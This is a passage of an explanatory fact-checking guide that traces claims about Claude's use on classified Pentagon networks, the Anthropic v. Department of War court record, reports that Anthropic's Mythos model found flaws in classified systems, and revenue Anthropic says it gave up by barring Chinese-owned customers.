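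Two days before Amodei's statement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, also without a source, that Anthropic was the first AI company "to get approved for classified military networks". NPR's wording, "permitted to be used", is closer to this than to Amodei's "deploy", so Allyn may have relied on an older account. Approval and deployment are different stages, so the three statements don't confirm one another.

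Shared mistakes are the best clue that two texts have a common origin, because people who research something separately rarely make the same mistake. Parameter (2026) and Circlo (2026) both wrote that a July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon would have made Claude the first frontier system authorized for classified networks. They were wrong, because Claude was already in use through Palantir by then. One site calls it the "inaugural" system and the other the "initial" one, and both embed the same social media post. One article is probably a rewrite of the other, or both are rewrites of a third.

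To trace a claim, a checker finds the earliest dated version, compares the wording at each step, and asks each writer who told them. The search can stop at a person who saw the system running or signed the approval. If it leads only to the company's press office, the checker still has no independent confirmation.

### The claim to be the only model on classified systems

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic makes a related claim, that Claude is "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Although Claude is Anthropic's own product, "reportedly" is accurate because the company can't see what else the Pentagon runs. The word is also a cue to look for the footnote.

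The footnote cites a New York Times article of 18 February by Sheera Frenkel and Julian Barnes. The next step is to find out who told them. If it was a Pentagon official, the claim has a source that could know and had no reason to flatter Anthropic. If it was someone at Anthropic, the company has cited itself by way of a newspaper. The lawyers did something close to that a page later, where their evidence for how the government uses Claude is Anthropic's own press release with Palantir. (Another footnote dates a blog post to June 2026, three months after the lawyers filed the complaint, so footnotes need checking for ordinary slips too.)

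Other filings in the case repeat Anthropic's account in the same way. In FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), five advocacy groups rely on Amodei's statement to describe the usage limits that applied from the start of Anthropic's Pentagon work. That is fine for a brief about free speech law, but it would be misleading to write that five organizations had confirmed the terms to a federal court.

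The newspapers mostly agreed that Claude was the only one on classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published a day after the Times article, stated this as fact and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as available only on unclassified systems. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) went further and called Anthropic the only company to have provided the Pentagon with AI technologies for classified systems. Without the qualifier "frontier", that claim is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's report of military users in 2024.

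The most useful evidence is a remark by an unnamed senior Pentagon official in the Inquirer's article of 24 February. The official repeated xAI's claim that its Grok model was ready for classified use and said the other companies were "close". Hegseth was trying that day to convince Anthropic that he could replace it, so the official had good reason to exaggerate how ready its rivals were. The official still described the other companies only as "close", which suggests they weren't ready yet.

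There is also evidence against the claim. DISA had authorized Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service for Secret information a year earlier, and Microsoft named Palantir as an early user in both its Secret and its Top Secret cloud. Perhaps the Pentagon never adopted the service at that level, or the reporters were counting only models that their own developers had agreed to supply. So Claude was probably the only leading model that the Pentagon was offering its own staff on classified systems in February 2026, though at least one other was probably authorized for use there. This doesn't establish who was first, because a company can be the only supplier in 2026 without having been the earliest in 2024.

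A named outsider also supported the more basic claim that Claude was on classified systems. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run Project Maven, wrote on social media that agencies were using Claude widely, including in classified settings. He noted that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side, which makes him more credible than a partner. But he wrote this on the day of Amodei's statement, after a week of news coverage, so he may have just read it somewhere.

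### Public records and their limits

Government records are independent of the company's account, at least when officials are recording their own actions. But most records of classified work leave out the facts in dispute.

Authorization listings are the easiest source to search. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for civilian agencies, publishes a catalogue of approved products. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so whether a product is listed shows nothing about Secret or Top Secret systems.

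Federal spending data, published at USAspending.gov, show which company an agency paid, how much it committed and when. They are useful for checking whether a contract exists and for separating its maximum value from actual spending, since an agency may have spent very little under an agreement "worth up to $200 million". But agencies can leave out contracts whose disclosure would harm national security, and the Pentagon's entries appear about 90 days late. Resellers are a bigger problem. When the Pentagon used Claude through Palantir, it paid Palantir, and the entry for a Palantir contract need not mention Claude. Anthropic's absence from the data is therefore weak evidence that the military wasn't using its models.

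Procurement notices on the government's contracting site, SAM.gov, describe what an agency wants to buy and sometimes at what classification level. The most useful notices for checking a company's claim to be the "only" supplier are justifications for skipping competition. An official has to explain in writing why no other company would do, and the agency normally has to publish the explanation with sensitive parts removed. But the official may have copied the explanation from the vendor's sales letter, in which case it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

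Testimony to Congress is stronger evidence than an interview because a witness who knowingly lies to a committee risks prosecution. The written answers that officials send after a hearing are often more precise than their spoken ones. It is important to check who was speaking, because a transcript may also include remarks by members of Congress, and the Constitution protects them from being prosecuted or sued over what they say in a hearing.

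Anyone can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold properly classified information and companies' confidential business information, and a contract for Claude on a classified network could contain a lot of both. A narrow request, such as one for the date of an approval, is more likely to succeed than one for "all records about Claude".

An agency may reply that it can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency refused to say whether any such records existed. Courts allow the reply when saying whether a record exists would reveal a secret.

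If an agency consistently replies that it can neither confirm nor deny having records, even when it has nothing to hide, the reply doesn't change the odds that records exist, though people are tempted to read it as a yes. The agency has to be consistent, because otherwise giving the reply would reveal that records exist. The letter is worth reading closely, because a reply that the agency has records and is withholding them does confirm that they exist.

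A requester can sometimes defeat a Glomar response by showing that the agency has already acknowledged what it now refuses to confirm or deny. Courts want an official, documented disclosure that matches the information requested and is just as specific. Leaks don't count, and statements by members of Congress generally don't either. An agency's filings in open court are much more promising.

### The lawsuit as evidence

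Anthropic's suit in California produced the best public evidence on Claude's military use, because it made the Pentagon hand over internal documents and respond to Anthropic's evidence. Readers need to know what kind of document each fact comes from to use this evidence properly.

Anthropic's claim that its model is the only one on classified systems appears in a complaint, which gives one side's account and isn't evidence. A defendant that files a formal answer has to respond to the allegations, and failing to deny a factual one generally counts as admitting it. The answer is therefore one of the first documents to look for in any such case.

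Declarations are sworn, so they count as evidence. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists six that Anthropic filed with its first motion. One came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who had worked closely with the Pentagon on integrating Claude and so presumably knew the history at first hand. Another, from Michael Mongan, one of its lawyers, had 27 exhibits, including Amodei's statement of 26 February. A lawyer who attaches a document this way normally swears only that it is a true copy, so filing the statement did not turn Amodei's claims to be first into sworn testimony.

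The two sides responded to each other's main points about Claude's use as follows.

| Point | Who put it forward | How the other side responded |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 | Anthropic, in sworn declarations | The government left it undisputed |
| Claude was in the Pentagon's "warfighting systems" | The Pentagon, in its own memo | Anthropic agrees that contractors put Claude into military systems |
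| Anthropic asked for a role in approving operations | The Pentagon, in the memo and a declaration | Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, and the judge found no evidence of any other restriction |
| An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | The Pentagon, in the memo and a declaration | Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, which is undisputed |

The government's main concessions were about risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the government backed away from the theory that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither concession is evidence of which network Claude was on.

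The Pentagon's accusations are better evidence that the military was using Claude in operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems", and that Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor clearly permitted the use. The two sides disagree about what the executive meant, but the complaint would make no sense if the military wasn't using Claude that way. It also fits the Journal's report about the Maduro raid, although Michael doesn't name the operation in the passages the court quotes.

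The orders that agencies sent out after Trump's ban are also useful evidence, because officials wrote them to carry out the ban, not to prove Anthropic's claims. The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. This shows that the nuclear agency had work under way with Claude in March 2026, but the orders don't give a start date, so they can't settle who was first at the National Laboratories.

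None of these passages contains the words "classified network". The law that Hegseth used in this case applies to "national security systems", which include systems for intelligence and for commanding troops. Many, but not all, of these systems are classified. The passages strongly suggest that Claude was on classified networks, especially when read with Anthropic's sworn evidence, but they do not prove it.

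#### Why an opponent's words count for more

In November 2024 Palantir's Shyam Sankar praised his company's work bringing Claude to classified environments. He was selling the product, so he had a motive to praise the work even if hardly anyone used it. Michael was trying to get rid of Anthropic. If Claude had been a failed trial that nobody used, he would have had a reason to say so, because that would have made the ban look harmless. Instead he described Claude as part of the systems that the military fights with.

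One weakness in this argument is that Michael also needed Claude to be important, because it couldn't pose much danger to important systems if none of them used it. His memo was therefore only partly against his own interest. It is still better evidence than Sankar's praise, mainly because the Pentagon is the user and knows what it runs.

A court opponent's silence about a claim is weaker evidence than an admission. The government may have left Anthropic's account of 2024 unchallenged because it was true, or because the date had no bearing on whether the ban was legal. Lawyers have little reason to dispute facts that can't change the result. Whether Anthropic was first was even less relevant, so the lack of a denial doesn't support Amodei's claim that it was.

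#### What the judges found

Judge Rita Lin's two rulings describe the history of Claude's use differently. In U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a provisional ruling from March, she relied on Ramasamy's declaration and wrote that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024. Her final ruling in August says only "since 2024" and cites a newer declaration from Anthropic. The newer declaration may describe some earlier use, which would matter a lot for the question of who was first, or she may just have been brief. Comparing the two declarations should show which.

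The March order also says that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret", again relying on an Anthropic declaration. That describes what the model is able and allowed to do, but doesn't show that anyone had given it such a document.

Michael said the March ruling contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). If the ruling's account of Claude's use since 2024 was one of them, the government had months to submit evidence before the August decision, which still lists that use as undisputed.

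Court hearings are another source, because a judge can question a government lawyer directly. Roger Parloff, who live-posted the July hearing for Lawfare, reported that Judge Lin sent the lawyers five questions beforehand. Answers given in court may be more candid than anything from a press office, but the official transcript is a better source to quote than a live blog.

The appeals court in Washington also dated the Pentagon's first use of Claude to 2024 and linked it to "various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy. The two courts disagreed about the law, but both had filings from the same two parties, so their agreement on the date is weaker confirmation than it seems.

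Even a good summary of a ruling can get a judge's position backwards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the Washington decision because Anthropic "did fall within" the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not."

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

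On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner's committee role puts him in a position to hear such things, but his account was secondhand, he wasn't testifying, and it's unclear whether "broke into" was Rudd's phrase or his own.

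Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean Mythos was able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

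A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, and finding one is different from using it to break in. But the official didn't quite contradict Warner. The statement leaves open whether Mythos or human testers later exploited the flaws. It also gives no number of systems, so it neither supports nor refutes "almost all".

By then a more dramatic version was circulating. Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026), a Russian news report published two days before the official spoke, reported that Mythos had hacked nearly all of the NSA's classified resources. Its source was The Economist, which had quoted Warner, who had been citing Rudd, the NSA's chief. Warner had said "our classified systems", meaning the government's, but at some point in the retelling these became the NSA's systems.

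Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, was much more careful. She distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it and pointed out that the Associated Press (AP) account depended on one unnamed official. Her article explains the evidence well but adds none. She goes too far the other way when she writes that there was no claim that any real system had been compromised, because Warner's remark sounds very much like one. Copies of the AP story in other outlets, such as the Winnipeg Free Press, count as the same report.

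The two original accounts may not be fully independent either, since Rudd's briefing and the official's knowledge probably come from the same test. But the speakers had different reasons to slant the story. Warner's version conveyed urgency, while an official might want the public to hear that the government had found its own weak spots in an exercise. Both accounts agree that somebody tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it turned up serious results within hours, so that part is fairly credible.

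This is more plausible because Anthropic said in sworn evidence in its lawsuit that it had given government partners access to Mythos. Judge Lin's August ruling also mentions that the NSA had begun deploying the model, but she attributes this to news reports. A reporter who cited the ruling as proof of the NSA's use would only be repeating those reports.

The refusals to comment are not evidence either way, because the NSA often declines to discuss its work whether a story is right or wrong, and Anthropic may have promised to keep the results secret. The lack of a public correction doesn't suggest that Warner was right either, because correcting him would have meant discussing the test.

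When every source is secondhand or unnamed, it is reasonable to believe what people with different motives agree on and to attribute the rest to whoever said it. A fair description of Mythos would be, "A US official says that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a joint test. Senator Warner has said that it broke into almost all classified systems, which no official has confirmed publicly." No good evidence supports a headline saying that Mythos hacked the NSA.

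Warner's office could clarify whether Rudd himself said "broke into" and what he counted as a system. Rudd could also answer some questions at an open hearing without describing any flaws. For example, he could say whether the testers got into any system or only listed ways to do it.

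## Checking revenue said to have been given up for policy reasons

Anthropic tightened its rules in September 2025 to shut out Chinese-owned companies, and it very probably lost some business as a result. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that this cost "several hundred million dollars". That sum is plausible but much harder to check, because he didn't say what period it covered or how Anthropic had worked it out.

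Forgone revenue is income that a company says it would have earned if it had not refused certain customers or uses. Accounts record only sales that took place, so an accountant has no invoice or payment to check the claim against. Estimating the loss requires comparing the company's actual revenue with what it would have earned without the refusals.

### How to calculate it

A reasonable estimate of forgone revenue *F* is

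*F* = (*s* × *t*) + *g* − *c* − *l*

| Term | Meaning | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | What the refused customers used to spend each month | Invoices, if it knows who owns each customer |
| *t* | The number of months the estimate covers | The date it closed each account, though the end date is a choice |
| *g* | Extra spending expected from growth | A sales forecast, ideally one from before the decision |
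| *c* | Spending that continued by other routes | Accounts it caught later, but not the ones it missed |
| *l* | Spending it would have lost anyway | Very little, because this depends on the customers' own plans |

Suppose the refused customers spent $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, and the company thinks growth would have added another $60 million. But $30 million of the spending continues through resellers and accounts in other names, and customers worth $40 million were about to switch to a cheaper model anyway. The policy therefore cost the company $110 million in revenue. A company that left out the two deductions would announce $180 million without having invented any figures. The deductions are easy to leave out because they are the hardest figures to document.

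The result also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Anthropic's terms already prohibited the use of Claude from China before September 2025, so the fair comparison is with a world in which Anthropic kept those terms and Chinese groups went on buying through subsidiaries abroad. Comparing with unrestricted sales in mainland China would give a much bigger loss because it would count sales Anthropic wasn't making.

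Forgone revenue also overstates forgone profit. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue and records the cloud providers' share as an expense. Part of any revenue forgone on those sales would therefore have gone to the cloud provider. Anthropic would also have needed computing capacity to serve the refused customers. If it was short of capacity in September 2025, losing them would have freed some for other buyers, and the net loss could have been close to zero. It did run short later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the company buys more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply.

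### From "low hundreds" to "several hundred"

The first public figure appeared in the Financial Times on 4 September 2025. *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025) reported that an unnamed Anthropic executive expected the effect on global revenues to be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The policy took effect that day, so the figure was a forecast, and the executive doesn't seem to have said what period it covered. Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), gives no figure.

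Other outlets soon repeated the number, but all of this coverage traces back to one person at Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) and RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* both credited the executive and the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called the same figure "estimated" without saying who had estimated it. Hughes's short summary for Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (2025), left the number out.

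In October 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control, but he gave no figure. In December Anthropic's head of national security described the policy to a Senate subcommittee, also without a figure (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Amodei put the amount at "several hundred million dollars" in his statement of 26 February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI* then presented both the amount and the patriotic motive as fact, although the article attributes them to Amodei.

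The claim improved in one way over those six months, because a named chief executive was now making it. But it had changed from a forecast to a statement about the past, the sum seemed to have grown, and the customers were described differently. Anthropic's rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another restricted region. Amodei called the customers "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel any such company to cooperate with the state, but a private Chinese firm might dispute that this makes its Singapore office "linked" to the party. Amodei added that the Pentagon had designated some of the firms as Chinese Military Companies. The Pentagon publishes a list of these companies, so Anthropic could make this part of the claim easy to check by naming one customer on it.

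None of these accounts mentions an outsider who saw the sales records. The Financial Times evidently relied on what the executive said, and the later articles relied on the Financial Times or on Amodei.

### Does the sum fit Anthropic's revenue?

"Low hundreds of millions" usually means roughly $100 million to $300 million, and "several hundred million" roughly $300 million to $700 million, so the ranges meet only at about $300 million. If Amodei was repeating the executive's estimate, either the estimate was about $300 million or he rounded it up.

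To judge whether either range is plausible, we need to know how big Anthropic was. The company usually described its size by run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. It put this at about $5 billion in August 2025, or around $420 million a month. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the run-rate at about $9 billion by the end of the year, or $750 million a month.

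Anthropic earned $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile that uses figures from the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The $9 billion run-rate was almost twice as high because sales grew so fast during the year. Revenue was $787 million in the second quarter (Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*) and $1.382 billion in the third, and subtraction leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth. At the third quarter's pace, a year's revenue would be $5.5 billion, so Anthropic appears to have reported its August run-rate honestly. But dividing a forgone sum by a run-rate gives a different percentage from dividing it by earned revenue.

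| Forgone sum | Share of August 2025 run-rate ($5 billion) | Share of revenue earned in 2025 ($4.585 billion) | Share of year-end run-rate ($9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| $300 million | 6% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| $700 million | 14% | 15.3% | 7.8% |

If the executive's estimate was for a year at the August level, it implies that the barred companies supplied between 2% and 6% of revenue, which is believable. Anthropic had many customers abroad, and nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail (2025)), though consumer use is weak evidence of what businesses pay. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue. If the same was true in August 2025, the top five brought in an average of about $250 million a year each, so one big Chinese technology group could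 have accounted for most of the executive's figure. The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule might affect, but it didn't report how much any of them spent on Claude.

Amodei's range is harder to believe if it describes annual sales at the time of the decision. A figure of $700 million would mean that one dollar in seven of Anthropic's sales came from companies it was about to bar, and that the executive's estimate was badly wrong.

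Growth could explain the difference. If the barred customers' spending had grown as fast as other customers', the executive's $100–300 million a year would have become $180–540 million a year by the end of December, which overlaps with "several hundred million". The run-rate kept rising and passed $30 billion by April 2026, so the same reasoning gives a higher figure for late February. Under this explanation, Amodei would have been giving a current annual rate, or a total that included future losses.

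It works less well if he meant revenue that Anthropic had already lost. The company earned roughly $5 billion in revenue between 4 September and 26 February. (This estimate adds the rest of September and the first eight weeks of 2026 to the fourth quarter, so it could be off by half a billion dollars.) Between 2% and 6% of $5 billion is again $100–300 million, and only the very top of that range reaches "several hundred".

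The two figures are therefore consistent only under assumptions that favor Anthropic. It is doubtful that the barred customers' spending would have grown as fast as other customers' spending, since Chinese groups had good models at home and were under some pressure to use them. Anthropic could resolve most of this doubt by publishing what the closed accounts had spent in the twelve months before the policy. An accountant could check that figure in the billing records without making any assumptions about growth.

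### Was the policy real, and was it costly?

The evidence that the policy exists is much better than the evidence of how much revenue it cost Anthropic. Anthropic published the ownership rule, its threshold and its date. The executive told the Financial Times that the rule covered customers who bought through cloud services as well as direct customers, and that Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals. RTÉ reports that Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specializes in AI and spent 15 years at international firms in China, told the news agency AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind.

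The policy was new only in that Anthropic looked at who owned a customer instead of where it was. Semafor was wrong to call it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's earlier terms already did that, and OpenAI had restricted developers in China from using its models through its API in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

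Competitors acted as if customers would soon be looking for a new supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that one promised compatibility with existing Claude workflows, which would make it easier for customers to leave. Alibaba had similarly offered developers free use of its Qwen model if they switched after OpenAI's restriction. A company wouldn't make such an offer if it thought nobody was affected, although the offer is also cheap publicity. The Chinese government's reaction is less useful, because a foreign ministry spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the situation and then objected in general terms to politicizing trade.

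A customer that lost access would be a better source than any of these, especially one willing to show its old bills. Anthropic named no such customers in its announcement, and it would have had confidentiality reasons not to.

Cook thought the immediate commercial effect "may be modest", because US companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market and Chinese groups were choosing local AI anyway. In the formula, his view amounts to a small *s* and a large *l*. He hadn't seen Anthropic's accounts, so this is informed opinion, not evidence about the company's sales. It also contradicts the executive less than it might seem to, because a $100 million loss is 2% of revenue at Anthropic's size, which most people would call modest.

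Enforcement is a bigger problem for the estimate. When Tom's Hardware wrote about the policy, Anthropic hadn't explained how it would apply the rule at cloud resellers worldwide. If a Chinese-owned company kept buying through a reseller, Anthropic still earned revenue from it, even if the terms prohibited the sale.

Some Chinese developers kept getting through. In February 2026, three days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results (Fortune (2026)). These accounts can't have added much to the total, because 16 million exchanges would bring in only $16 million at a dollar each, and most probably cost far less. If the barred customers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly all of that money must have come from ordinary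 business use.

The accusation matters more for judging motive. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and it allows a competitor to catch up cheaply. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for the ownership rule, and wrote that the barred companies could use it to compete with American ones. A company that stops selling to firms that might copy its product is protecting its future sales. Amodei's wording allows for this, since he wrote only that such decisions went against Anthropic's "short-term interest". The executive also said that Anthropic wanted to draw attention to a "significant problem", and Anthropic used the announcement to argue for strong export controls. The policy may well have been sincere, but Anthropic was also getting something in return for the revenue it gave up.

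### What the stock market filings add

Anthropic had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version on 26 October 2026 and an amendment with newer accounts on 2 November. Companies face legal liability for false statements in an S-1, so the "several hundred million" figure would be more credible if Anthropic had repeated it there.

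The number does not appear in published accounts of the filing. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) picks out seven China-related disclosures, including distillation, chip supply and a cyberattack that Anthropic blames on a Chinese state-backed group, but the list includes neither a forgone sum nor revenue from Chinese customers. The closest item is a warning that future US rules could shrink Anthropic's market by stopping it from serving customers with links to China. Sacra breaks revenue down by customer size and payment type, but not by region. Summaries leave things out, so a firm answer requires searching the S-1 and every amendment for "China", "majority-owned" and "forgo".

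A regional breakdown of revenue would be of limited use. American accounting rules generally require a listed company to report revenue from its home country separately from revenue abroad, in the notes to its financial statements. But the September policy was aimed partly at Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, according to a person who spoke to the Financial Times. A company that sorts its sales by the customer's location would count these subsidiaries under Singapore, not China. Only a breakdown by the customer's owner would show what Anthropic gave up.

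If Anthropic did leave the sum out, that wouldn't show the sum was false. The company had a reason to make its sacrifices look large in February and small in October, because a sacrifice that impresses the Pentagon may worry shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, concludes that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety".

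The S-1 includes a relevant estimate, that customers Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the October version already included this estimate. Revenue for those months was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid Anthropic about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

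This partly supports Anthropic's claim, because it shows that the company can sort revenue by whether customers were allowed to buy, and it makes it easier to believe that a few percent of 2025 sales came from Chinese-owned groups. But a barred company that hid its ownership and kept buying would seem to count as a rule-breaker, and Anthropic can't have forgone money that it was still collecting. EconoTimes gives no breakdown by type of violation, so Chinese-owned companies could account for anywhere from almost none to most of this revenue. Anthropic also didn't estimate how much of it would be lost by enforcing its rules more strictly.

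Anthropic also estimated in its financial accounts that price cuts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, Sacra reports. A loss from price cuts is easier to estimate because the company knows how much customers used and can multiply that by the old price, although some customers would presumably have used less at that price. Once Chinese-owned firms' accounts are closed, Anthropic has no actual usage on which to base an estimate of the lost revenue. But it could still have stated the period and cause of that loss, as it did for the price cuts.

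Until it does, a reporter could fairly write, "Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned companies. When the policy began in 2025, an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions."

### The losses Anthropic swore to in court

Less than two weeks after Amodei's statement, Anthropic made another claim about lost revenue in its complaint against the government over the supply chain risk designation. It said the measures were "jeopardizing hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term". Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, gave more detail in a sworn declaration, which The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length.

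Rao's team had estimated the loss under different assumptions about how customers would interpret the government's orders. If customers thought they only had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If many feared that any dealings with Anthropic would cost them government contracts, the company could lose "multiple billions". Rao expected defense contractors to be the most cautious and thought revenue from them could fall by 50% to 100%.

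This claim is better than Amodei's because it comes from a named person who would know, covers a stated period (2026), gives the assumption behind each figure, and was made under oath. But it was a forecast, and Rao was trying to persuade a judge that Anthropic needed urgent protection, so he had a strong reason to estimate high. His two figures also differed by a factor of perhaps ten depending on one assumption about how customers would behave, even though the same finance team produced both with full access to the accounts.

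The later accounts allow a partial check on Rao's declaration. He swore that Anthropic's revenue since it began selling had exceeded $5 billion. That is consistent with the reported $9 billion run-rate, because Anthropic earned only $4.585 billion in the whole of 2025. If anything, he was cautious. Even at the December rate, Anthropic would have earned about another $1.6 billion by the time it sued on 9 March, so the true total was probably above $6 billion. He may have been using accounts that ended in December.

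Rao's forecast of losses can't be checked in the same way. A court suspended the government's ban in late March, so the situation he described never fully came about. Anthropic's revenue also rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.555 billion in the second, and with growth that fast, even a loss of $1 billion wouldn't be visible in the total. For the same reason, although revenue grew by almost half in the quarter after Anthropic barred the Chinese customers, that growth isn't evidence that the policy cost it nothing.

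### A comparable claim from OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar claim when he said OpenAI had turned down classified deals that Anthropic took, though he gave no figure. OpenAI would find it harder than Anthropic to estimate the revenue it gave up, because a customer that never signed has no past bills, so *s* is zero. The whole estimate would depend on what the work might have been worth.

The refusal itself may be easier to prove, however. Somebody must have offered OpenAI the deals, and a written offer or an official who remembers making one would confirm that part of Altman's story without access to the company's accounts. OpenAI can also point to its own restrictions on Chinese developers, which came more than a year before Anthropic's ownership rule, but it doesn't seem to have told the public how much revenue they cost.

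## Checking claims about safeguards in military contracts

In February 2026 OpenAI claimed that its new Pentagon contract had better safeguards than Anthropic's. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that outsiders can't confirm this because neither company has published its full contract. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI kept more technical control over its models, while Anthropic had firmer written prohibitions.

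On 27 February, the day Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines": the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI wrote that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

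Much of the evidence needed to check this claim is in other companies' files, as it is with a claim to be first. "Any previous agreement" would include xAI's deal for classified systems, which Axios had reported on 23 February. OpenAI probably hadn't read Anthropic's contract either, since it qualified the comparison with "based on what we know".

"More guardrails" could also refer to their number or their strength. OpenAI has more by number, with three red lines to Anthropic's two restrictions, but one firm prohibition can be a stronger safeguard than three with exceptions.

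### What OpenAI published

| Part of the agreement | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | Contract text, 28 February |
| Limits on weapons, high-stakes decisions, private information and domestic policing | Contract text, 28 February |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Text of an amendment, 2 March |
| No use by the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies | A description, 2 March |
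| Limits stay tied to today's laws and policies | A description |
| OpenAI runs its own safety systems, in the cloud only, with security-cleared staff involved | A description |
| OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | A description |
| Type of contract and procedure for disputes | Nothing |

The published clauses are weaker than the red lines. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the clause would prohibit very little if the Pentagon decided that minimal human judgment was appropriate. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked how the department decides what is appropriate, and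 noted that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The clause on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to decisions that already require a person's approval.

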